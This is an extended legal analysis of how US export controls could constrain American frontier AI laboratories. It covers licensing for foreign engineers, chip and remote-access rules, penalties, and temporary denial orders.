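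Cancelling the foreign engineers' passwords might not be enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for indirect access, such as coding tools and automated agents that send requests to a restricted model. A laboratory probably has many of these, and might have to switch some off for everyone until it could separate the foreign users from the rest, much as Anthropic did with its customers.

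The rule restricts only what foreign engineers receive, so they can still tell their American colleagues what they know. An engineer who has lost access can write instructions for whoever takes over her work, as long as nobody shows her new code or results.

### Applying for a license

A laboratory has to file a separate application for each foreign person, according to Just Security. Each application includes the person's resume, which officials use to judge the risk that she will pass the technology on. The laboratory must keep her away from the controlled work while it waits for an answer.

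BIS and the other departments that review applications seldom disagree enough to need a committee. BIS processed roughly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, of which only 614 went to the first committee and 45 to the next one. The departments would probably disagree more often about applications for access to an unreleased frontier model.

If BIS approves an application, it can attach conditions, usually based on the company's technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for who may see controlled technology. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and self-evaluation.

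Just Security suggests matching the screening to the job:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs dangerous tests would face questions about travel to certain countries and business or personal ties there.
- The few people who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something closer to the vetting for a security clearance.

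If BIS adopted conditions like these, a foreign engineer might be allowed to run experiments but not to copy the weights. Most training work could continue under such a license, so whether and when BIS grants it matters much more than the conditions.

License requirements would affect some nationalities more than others. License exceptions in the EAR let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries. According to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, although China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. Some of a model's answers could also fall under the State Department's weapons rules, and the department has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals under those rules, so a lab might have to exclude its Chinese employees from some weapons-related tests.

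### How long BIS takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal 2023, in an average of 38 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without a decision and denied 2 percent. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives about 30,500 applications for calendar year 2025, with an average of 62 days. These figures cover all licenses, and neither report separates out deemed exports, so the approval rate for foreign engineers could be quite different.

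In a letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators blamed the agency's current leadership for the slowdown from 38 days to 62. That is only partly fair, because by BIS's count the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. BIS also points out that the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025.

But the average probably understates how long BIS takes, because it counts only applications that BIS has finished processing. The senators cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit in the law. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), companies that trade with China reported applications that had been pending for one to two years. Of those surveyed, 56 percent said comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Only 30 percent thought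 BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

Licensing has also been slow for exports to friendly countries. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites industry data showing that licenses to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) reported that processing times were the longest in more than 30 years. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reported much longer waits than the official average of 38 days, though CSIS cautions that many worked in semiconductors, where licenses may be harder to get.

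A laboratory applying for a license today could reasonably plan for a wait of two to three months, with a serious chance of a much longer one. The administration could process the applications in a week if it wanted to. In June, Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement with a single letter.

### How many AI researchers are foreign persons

Laboratories don't publish the immigration status of their staff, and most available figures measure something else, such as where researchers were born or studied. According to Just Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. Oschinski (2025) states in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI skills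 are foreign-born. Just Security also cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo of where researchers at leading AI conferences earned their first degrees.

| Published figure | What it counts | People in it who are not foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers | Born or educated abroad | Naturalized citizens, permanent residents, refugees and asylees, and Americans who studied abroad |
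| Most PhD-level AI talent in the United States | Born abroad | Naturalized citizens, permanent residents, refugees and asylees |
| 38% of authors at leading AI conferences | First degree from a Chinese university | The same groups as in the first row (many others in this figure don't work in the United States at all) |

A count of non-citizens would be more useful, but it would still include permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees, who need no license.

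The 70 percent figure is still a useful ceiling on the share of leading researchers who are foreign persons, because almost every foreign person was born abroad. If half of the 70 percent have become citizens or permanent residents, foreign persons make up at most 35 percent of leading researchers, and if three quarters have, at most about 18 percent. Young researchers have had less time to get a green card, and Oschinski warns that immigration waits are growing, which keeps people in the foreign person category for longer. But a laboratory's technical staff also includes many software engineers, who may be more likely to be American than its leading researchers.

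A share between 15 and 45 percent seems plausible for a frontier laboratory, though this is a guess. It could be much higher or lower on the team that runs the training.

### Work that needs no license

A laboratory could move some of its foreign staff to work that the EAR does not cover. The EAR excludes published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret. A foreign researcher could therefore study published models or write papers on a new training method that the laboratory intends to publish. BIS could not restrict this work with an is-informed letter under section 744.22(b), because that power covers only items subject to the EAR.

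This would keep people usefully employed but wouldn't help much with the next frontier model. A laboratory keeps its best methods secret from competitors, and research it intends to keep secret does not qualify as fundamental research.

BIS has also exempted deemed exports from some of its controls. Under the June 2026 text of section 742.6, the license requirements for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". Those controls therefore would not require a company to get a license before showing a Chinese engineer in California how to design a restricted AI chip. BIS replaced some of the chip controls in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so a laboratory would have to check the new text before relying on the exemption.

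The exemption began with the October 2022 chip controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The Commerce Department's inspector general objected to it, warning in the title of a *Management Alert* (2023) of a "significant risk of unauthorized technology release to China's military".

For certain quantum and advanced chipmaking technology, BIS exempted from license requirements most foreign employees and contractors who already had their jobs on September 6, 2024. The exemption extended to later versions of the same technology. It covered Chinese nationals, except for one type of chip technology that BIS handled under a separate general license. Companies needed licenses mainly for later hires from countries such as China and Russia.

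The 2025 rule on model weights also exempted most regular employees. BIS evidently understood that American technology companies depend on foreign staff, and it wrote its published rules to avoid disrupting those companies. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no such exemption at first. An official who wanted to disrupt training would have to leave the exemption out deliberately.

### A laboratory with 2,000 technical staff

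Suppose Commerce sends a letter to a laboratory that employs 2,000 technical staff and is halfway through a training run. The letter covers the new model's weights, the private training code and the unpublished know-how, and it applies to all foreign persons.

The harm to the run depends on which people lose access as well as how many, because some jobs need rare skills. Suppose the run depends on 20 such jobs, like fixing the network that links the chips or working out why the model has suddenly stopped improving. Three people can do each job, and each of them has a probability *p* of being a foreign person, where *p* is the company-wide share of foreign persons. The chance that all three people for one job lose access is *p*³, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 jobs is 1 − (1 − *p*³)²⁰.

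| Share of foreign persons | Locked out on day one | Still working | Chance that at least one job has nobody left | Same chance if five people can do each job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 1,700 | 7% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 600 | 1,400 | 42% | 5% |
| 45% | 900 | 1,100 | 85% | 31% |

More than a thousand engineers can keep working even at the highest share of foreign staff. But at a laboratory where 30 percent of the staff are foreign persons, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one important job will have no one left who can do it. Training two more people for each important job cuts that chance to about 5 percent. This would be fairly inexpensive, and laboratories have had good reason to do it since June.

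These chances are higher if foreign engineers tend to work in the same specialties, which seems likely when people recruit former classmates and colleagues. But losing all three experts would not necessarily end the run. They can explain the job to an American replacement, who has the code and can probably learn the rest, though something may break first.

At the 30 percent share, the laboratory would file 600 applications. BIS handled nearly 590 a week in 2025, so this would be about a week's work for the whole agency, which it could manage if officials wanted to. If the laboratory took ten days to file the applications and BIS took its 2025 average of 62 days to process them, the foreign engineers would return after 72 days. By then the laboratory would have lost about 6 percent of a year's technical work. If the wait lasted a full year, it would lose 30 percent.

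At 2023 rates, BIS would approve about 510 of the 600 applications, return about 80 and deny about 10. But if the letter were based on section 744.22(b), as the June order partly was, BIS would apply a presumption of denial and might deny nearly all of them.

### Whether this would stop training

A team of citizens and permanent residents could lawfully do everything a training run requires, from writing the code to fixing the cluster. The laboratory would break the law only if it let its foreign staff receive controlled material without a license. Albergotti's suggestion that developing frontier models could become illegal therefore goes too far.

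License requirements would probably slow most laboratories rather than stop them. If the remaining engineers couldn't keep a training run going, they could save the model and pause the run until the laboratory had trained replacements or received licenses. Meanwhile, the chips could run older models for customers or train smaller ones.

A de facto halt is still possible, but only if several conditions hold at once. The letter would have to cover the code and know-how as well as the weights, foreign staff would have to have most of the key skills, and BIS would have to refuse the licenses or leave them pending. The laboratory would also have to fail to find or train enough Americans. This is most likely at a small company. If a developer has only 40 technical staff and its two experts on large training runs are both on work visas, it might have to stop.

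An order covering the whole industry would slow development more than an order against one company, because every laboratory would be competing for the same American specialists. It still wouldn't stop training at the biggest laboratories unless foreign persons had nearly all the necessary expertise, and the published figures are not good evidence that they do.

### Lasting costs

A laboratory that restricts more people than the order requires could break discrimination law. Federal immigration law generally forbids employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. People on temporary visas don't have this particular protection, so a laboratory can keep them away from a controlled model as the order requires. But advertising for "US citizens only" would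 be a serious risk, because the order would allow the laboratory to hire a permanent resident.

The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had refused to hire refugees and asylees because it wrongly believed that export control law required this. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the underlying law has not changed. A separate federal law forbids discrimination based on national origin, and a laboratory could violate it by taking only its Chinese engineers off a project when an export control order covered all foreign persons.

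State law also makes vetting harder. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. The federal government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. A week before the Anthropic letter, a presidential memorandum directed security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting.

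Losing talent would probably do more damage than the lawsuits. Rozenshtein expects that a control on weights would make it very difficult for American laboratories to attract foreign researchers in the long term. China is already recruiting them, including leading researchers with no ties to China, according to Just Security. A researcher on a work visa is also less able to wait for a license than her employer is. If the laboratory lets her go, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, and BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license in 2025.

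Lifting an order might not reassure foreign researchers. The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that officials had discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models before the Anthropic letter, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. A researcher choosing between San Francisco and London now has to consider that officials could revive the idea.

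## Controls on chips and computing power

A laboratory that can staff a training run with Americans still needs chips, the goods that BIS controls most tightly. ECCN 3A090 covers the most powerful AI chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers servers and other equipment that contain them.

BIS classifies the chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works with (National Law Review, 2026). An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. BIS also looks at performance density, roughly a chip's TPP relative to its size. It adopted that test in October 2023 to replace one based on how fast chips exchange data, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger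 Yard* (2023).

### From a design office in California to a data center in Texas

American companies design most frontier AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. A chip bound for an American laboratory may therefore cross the Pacific twice, first as a design file and then as a finished product. The table traces one such chip from a large American designer.

| Step | How the law treats it | License needed? |
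|---|---|---|
| American engineers design the chip in California | No export | No |
| The designer sends the design to a factory in Taiwan | Export of technology | Usually not, because Taiwan is not on the list of restricted countries |
| The factory hands the chip to a packaging company in Taiwan | In-country transfer | Not if BIS has approved or authorized the designer |
| Another company builds the chip into a server in Malaysia | Reexport from Taiwan | Yes, unless an exception or exclusion applies |
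| The server arrives in Texas | Import | No |
| The laboratory trains a model on it | No export | No |

American law covers the middle steps even though they happen abroad. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, BIS has a foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, like the one it wrote for model weights, and the chips stay subject to the EAR inside a foreign-made server. BIS has kept a license exception for chip manufacturing, which can cover steps like the one in Malaysia, according to the same article.

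The factory also has to check who designed the chip. BIS set up this system in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and tightened it in November 2026. If the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", the factory now needs a license to transfer a chip covered by the main part of ECCN 3A090, whatever its destination. The big American designers should qualify for one of these categories. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in some other countries, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

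Chip controls have little effect on domestic training because a shipment from a foreign country to Texas is neither an export nor a reexport, and a chip that stays in Texas is never exported. In January 2026 the government began charging a 25 percent tariff on certain chips that enter the country for testing on their way to China, but it did so under trade law, not export control law. A tariff also makes a chip more expensive without making it illegal to use.

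Sending a chip design to Taiwan is plainly an export and handing over a chip there is an in-country transfer, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could require a license for both. If it refused the licenses, American laboratories would lose most of their supply of new chips, even without a rule about domestic training. This approach fits the text of the Export Control Reform Act better than any other way of using chip controls against American laboratories.

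The requirement would still be a very poor way to halt a training run. A run under way uses chips already in the data center, so the shortage might not affect the laboratory for months. It would affect every American buyer, including banks and universities. The requirement would also have less effect on chips made in American factories. BIS could try to limit it to chips meant for one laboratory, but a chip designer can decide who gets a chip long after the factory has made it.

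### Foreign sales and American supply

If factories can make only so many advanced chips, limits on foreign sales can leave more for American laboratories. The government accepted this reasoning when it included conditions to protect American buyers in its policy on chip sales to China. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, The Computer & Internet Lawyer, 2026), and BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026.

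The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the chip, and that making more for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans. They also limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the number shipped to American users. A company that has shipped 200,000 of a chip to American users could send at most 100,000 to China and Macau combined.

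People who want priority for American buyers can argue that every wafer used for a Chinese order could have gone to an American laboratory. Chipmakers can reply that foreign sales help pay for designing the next chip, and that factories can expand if there are enough orders. Which side is right depends on how scarce factory capacity is, which changes from year to year. On either view, blocking sales to China in the hope of slowing AI everywhere may give American laboratories more chips, at least for a while.

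### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for years they rented them in places like Malaysia and Singapore. BIS addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the name given to it by an executive order.

The main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Companies also count if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, as with the French subsidiary of a Chinese group.

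Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. National Law Review calculates that five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system also exceed it.

This is a small amount of computing power by frontier standards. At realistic speeds, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the 2025 rule on model weights. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, but its limit is low enough to cover many companies that only run or adapt such models. WilmerHale points out that the 2025 rule let companies export more than twice this amount without a license if the order counted as low-volume.

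BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, including those connected only by a network, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings. BIS also counts indirect access, so renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either.

Sellers have to look into the data center's customers and who owns them. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the company reports it. BIS reviews license applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial.

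BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which these chips need a license regardless of the customer, because it considers them likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports that name the parties and give the model, TPP and quantity of the chips.

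Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Counted from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. After that they may "face future export restrictions".

### Whether the statute allows it

Lawyers disagree about how much of this ECRA permits. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". That description is convincing for new shipments, because sending a chip from California to Malaysia is clearly an export, and BIS has long required licenses because of what will happen to an item after it arrives.

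Chips already abroad are a harder case, because BIS has to rely on its view that a change of use is itself an in-country transfer. WilmerHale objects that, to the extent the rule requires a license for providing computing power itself, it regulates a service that BIS used to treat as outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the rule more mildly, as a material narrowing of BIS's earlier position rather than a complete reversal.

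BIS has the stronger textual argument on this point. A data center in Malaysia that switches its chips from serving a local bank to serving a Chinese AI company has arguably changed their end use, which is enough under the statutory definition. A court could still decide that the end use is renting out computing power in both cases.

BIS's case is much weaker for rentals to existing customers, because a data center that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 is not doing anything new. BIS required a license within 90 days, but WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS's threat of "future" restrictions may mean it doubts whether continuing the rental is a violation.

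BIS goes further and claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* describes. The rule covers chips "for an entity" of this kind, which BIS now interprets to include a company that buys the chips for someone else to hold, or that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS tells violators to report themselves.

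Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements significant but contestable. The timing supports this view, because Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* still stated in January 2026 that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. BIS can answer that its reading covers only a data center's main customer, so the Act would have given it new powers over all the other customers. That answer is reasonable, but it does little to help companies that relied on the published opinions.

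Although BIS issued the rule, it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### Where chip controls could affect an American laboratory

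Export controls on chips apply most obviously to an American laboratory's own data centers abroad. Every chip the laboratory sends there from the United States is an export, and BIS can require a license for it.

So far BIS has mostly spared American companies. In 2024 it adopted a presumption of approval for American end users under a related control, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). In 2026 it excluded them from the requirement for the five new countries. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Legal 500 reports that most shipments there need a license, with a presumption of approval, but that no license is needed if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved companies.

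BIS could withdraw this favorable treatment. The Secretary of Commerce can already add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS could also delete the exclusion for American companies, or require a license for chips going to any foreign data center that trains very large models. If BIS's view of changes in end use is correct, it could require an American laboratory to get a license before starting a training run on chips the laboratory already has in Norway.

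How much this would hurt a laboratory depends on what share of its capacity it plans to build overseas. Reliable public figures are scarce, so the following examples are hypothetical. Suppose a laboratory plans a 100-day training run that would use all of its capacity. If a tenth of that capacity is overseas and BIS blocks it, the run would take about 111 days at home. If a quarter is overseas, it would take about 133 days. In practice, a laboratory might keep training at home and use its foreign sites to serve customers. If BIS blocked those sites, the laboratory would have to move some customers to chips in the United States or serve fewer of them. In either case, the block would delay the laboratory but fall short of a de facto halt.

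Renting capacity from a foreign company is riskier. If a Malaysian company builds a data center and rents all of it to an American laboratory, the company receiving the chips is Malaysian, so the exclusion applies only if the laboratory counts as the "end user". It probably doesn't under the older view that a cloud customer receives only a service, but the laboratory has a good argument under BIS's new view that a company using most of a data center's computing power can be its "remote end user". The laboratory would be sensible to get an answer from BIS before signing the lease.

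A data center's other tenants can also affect whether a shipment needs a license. Section 744.24 applies to chips going to a data center that provides too much computing power to Chinese companies, not just to the chips those companies will use. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in the data center, the operator's next shipment may need a license even if every new chip is for the American laboratory. WilmerHale adds that the rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies, so a laboratory that rents out spare capacity abroad also has to check its customers.

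A laboratory's customers could also trigger a license requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license may be necessary when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. According to Holland & Knight, this covers a permitted customer that trains, helps to train, or provides a model for a Chinese company. Volvo Cars, for example, is Swedish, but its ultimate parent is in China. If an American laboratory used a data center in Norway to train a model for Volvo, the chip supplier might need a license to ship more chips there. It is less clear whether selling Volvo ordinary access to an existing model would count, or how much of the computing power BIS would attribute to a single customer.

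According to National Law Review, section 744.24 does not cover chips in American data centers, so the laboratory could avoid its controls by doing the same work in Texas.

BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies could still apply there, because BIS's power over US persons does not depend on an export. In the same guidance, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. That is far larger than the new rule's threshold implies, since 758 H100s in ordinary servers use about one megawatt.

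The warning would not stop an American laboratory from training a shopping assistant in Texas for the US subsidiary of a Chinese retailer. Even if BIS refused a license for a customer linked to military intelligence, the laboratory could still use the same chips to train its own next model.

### What a rule on domestic clusters would need

BIS has already written much of what it would need to regulate clusters (large groups of linked chips) inside the United States. Section 744.24 contains a measure of computing power, a way to add up linked sites, and a duty to know who is using the chips. BIS would have to raise the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which would cover many companies and universities that are far from the frontier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a TPP of about 1.6 billion, more than 130 times the current threshold.

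BIS would also need to know where the chips are. The monthly reports it now receives cover shipments to the five countries, not deliveries within the United States, so it would have to require similar reports from domestic suppliers. It would probably also have to ask laboratories to declare large training runs before they start, because a cluster looks much the same whether it is training a model or serving customers.

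The main obstacle is that section 744.24 depends on a chip either moving to a foreign country or changing its use inside one. Neither happens when a laboratory in Texas buys chips from an American supplier and begins a training run. ECRA's power over US persons does not cover ordinary training either, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend controls only to remote access by foreign persons, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains.

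An official might try to get around this by attaching conditions to export licenses. The January 2026 rule is a partial precedent, because Nvidia can get the more favorable license review for sales to China only if it protects supply to its American buyers. BIS could do the reverse and approve sales to China only if Nvidia stopped supplying a particular American laboratory, or supplied only laboratories that accepted limits on training.

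Nvidia would have little reason to agree to the condition. Under the 50 percent limit, it can sell China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells to Americans, and it could keep all its American customers by giving up the license. A laboratory that lost its supply could also buy from another chipmaker or rent from a cloud company. BIS would also have to defend a condition that sent advanced chips to China to keep them from an American company, which is close to the opposite of what Congress passed ECRA to do.

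## Penalties and denial orders as pressure on US companies

The chip controls don't stop a laboratory from training a model in Texas. But a company that breaks an export control elsewhere in its business, for instance by showing restricted code to a foreign engineer, can face fines, criminal charges and a ban on taking part in exports. It might pause a training run to avoid these penalties, even if no order required it to.

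### What each violation can cost

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. 4819, willfully violating the EAR or an order issued under ECRA is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The section also covers people who permit or approve a violation, so an executive who told foreign engineers to keep working in defiance of an is-informed letter would risk prison.

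A convicted company can lose the property it used to commit the violation, along with the technology it exported. Commerce can also bar it from exporting for up to ten years, even if the conviction was for lying to federal officials rather than for an export crime.

Commerce can impose civil penalties without proving that a violation was willful. The maximum fine for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The adjusted figure is $374,474, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that this 2025 figure still applies because the government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed for a new adjustment.

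These fines could grow quickly if each release to a foreign person counts as a violation. Suppose a laboratory receives an is-informed letter and lets its 600 foreign engineers keep working on the restricted code. If BIS counts one release per engineer, the maximum fine is about $225 million. If it counts one release per engineer on each of 20 working days, the 12,000 violations bring the maximum to about $4.5 billion.

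A penalty based on the transaction value could be even larger. An engineer who opens a file at work doesn't pay for it, so there is no invoice. In such cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may consider the market value of the item or the economic benefit to the company under its settlement guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. If BIS valued the weights of a frontier model at $5 billion, the maximum penalty for a single release would be $10 billion. The laboratory would reply that it gave an employee access and did not sell her the model, which seems right.

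BIS usually settles for much less than the maximum penalty. Before it files formal charges, it generally counts only the most serious violation in each transaction. Its guidelines then set a starting penalty based on how serious the case is and whether the company reported itself.

| Case | Company reported itself | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
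| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

A laboratory that misread a letter and reported its mistake would probably be treated leniently. Ignoring the letter would be willful, and willfulness is one of the main factors that make a case egregious.

The largest recent fines are small by the standards of frontier AI. Cadence, one of the chip-design software companies that received letters in May 2025, settled a separate case two months later, admitting 61 violations and agreeing to a civil penalty of $95,312,000, according to DLA Piper (2025). That is about $1.56 million per violation, more than four times the flat maximum, so BIS must have based the penalty on the value of the transactions. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime, and owed more than $140.6 million in total after the agencies credited some payments against each other, according to the U.S. Department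 of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 over exports to Huawei, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025). Even that is less than half of one percent of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026, so a fine of this size would not force a leading laboratory to stop training.

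### Using a model after a violation

One paragraph of section 4819 could affect domestic training much more directly. It forbids anyone to store, use, transfer or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred "in connection with the item", unless they have authorization. This applies even if the item has never left the country.

Suppose a letter from Commerce covers the weights of a half-trained model, and a manager lets a foreign engineer copy them without a license. Read literally, the paragraph bars the manager's American colleagues from using those weights once they know what happened. They would need permission from Commerce to continue the training run, and Commerce could refuse or attach conditions.

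This is probably the closest ECRA comes to a power to stop a particular training run, but it works only against a laboratory that has already broken the rules. The laboratory would also argue that Congress meant to stop people from dealing in illegally exported goods, and that one engineer's mistake can't make a model on a server in Texas unusable for everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's order against Cadence involved items that the company had reason to know had already gone to a Chinese military university in violation of the rules. Applying the same restriction to a model that never left the building would go much further, and a court might well reject it.

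The next section of the Code lets Commerce enforce ECRA by searching, detaining and seizing items subject to controls. Officials might try to use this power to take the drives holding the weights. They would presumably need evidence of a violation first, and a laboratory that followed its letter would not have given them any.

### How BIS issues a temporary denial order

Commerce can impose a civil fine only after giving the company notice and the chance of a formal hearing. A temporary denial order is much faster. The procedure is in 15 CFR 766.24, eCFR's *Temporary denials*:

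1. BIS asks the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for an order, without telling the company or hearing its side. The Assistant Secretary is also a BIS official.
2. BIS has to show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation".
3. If the Assistant Secretary signs, the order takes effect for up to 180 days. It must describe the expected violation and explain why there was no hearing.
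4. BIS can request a renewal at least 20 days before the order expires. The company can oppose it in writing, and gets a hearing if it asks for one.
5. The company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the government. The judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the head of BIS then has five working days to make it. The order stays in force in the meantime.

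A violation can count as imminent if it is about to happen or is likely to happen at some point. BIS can show that a future violation is likely by pointing to past violations that were deliberate, significant or covert. Technical or negligent mistakes are weaker evidence.

A laboratory that obeys a license requirement therefore gives BIS little basis for a denial order. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, it removed the best argument for one. If it had kept them running for foreign users, BIS could have cited a deliberate violation that was certain to continue.

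If investigators find that a laboratory with hundreds of foreign engineers told them to stay away from a model but left their passwords working, BIS could reasonably argue that the laboratory is likely to break a license requirement eventually. The number of foreign engineers alone would be a poor argument, since it would apply to many Silicon Valley companies.

A temporary denial order can last for years, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can renew it any number of times. BIS introduced renewals of up to a year for companies that show a pattern of repeated or continuing violations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It first issued its order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, in March 2008 and was still renewing it in 2024.

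Appeals can also take longer than expected under the rules. In a case published in the Federal Register (2026), two parties appealed an August 2022 order in February 2026. The judge took three months to recommend dismissing the appeal as moot.

### What a denial order would forbid a laboratory

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes standard wording for denial orders in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*. The denied company may not "participate in any way in any transaction" involving an item exported or to be exported from the United States. The ban extends to "any other activity subject to the EAR", and it covers negotiating, financing and benefiting from a transaction as well as shipping the goods. A second part of the order bars everyone else from exporting items to the denied company, helping it acquire exported items, or servicing exported items that it owns or controls.

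| Activity | Under a standard denial order |
|---|---|
| Sending software or weights to foreign customers | Forbidden |
| Selling foreign customers access through an API | Disputed, because it may not be an export |
| Sending chips to the laboratory's data centers abroad, or repairing them there | Forbidden |
| Showing private code to foreign engineers in the United States | Forbidden, even if the code is EAR99 |
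| Buying chips in the United States for use there | Generally allowed |
| Training in the United States with citizens and permanent residents | Allowed |
| Serving US citizens in the United States | Allowed, unless the customer will export what it receives |

A denial order would restrict the laboratory's foreign staff more than most license requirements would. The June 2026 letter covered only two named models, but a standard denial order covers every item subject to the EAR, including the EAR99 code and know-how that a laboratory can normally share with a Canadian or Indian engineer without a license. Under such an order, the engineer could not see new private code on any project.

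The laboratory would also lose most of the use of its foreign data centers. If it owned American chips in Norway, no contractor could repair or test them, and the laboratory could hardly keep using them. Serving foreign customers from Texas would avoid this problem, but a cautious company would probably stop that too, because Commerce took the position in June that remote use is a form of release.

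Section 4819 authorizes Commerce to take away a violator's ability to export, reexport or transfer items in-country, but not to stop the violator from using its own property in the United States. A government lawyer might argue that training is an "activity subject to the EAR", since the chips, code and weights are all subject to the EAR, but BIS can't add to its statutory power through the wording of its standard denial order.

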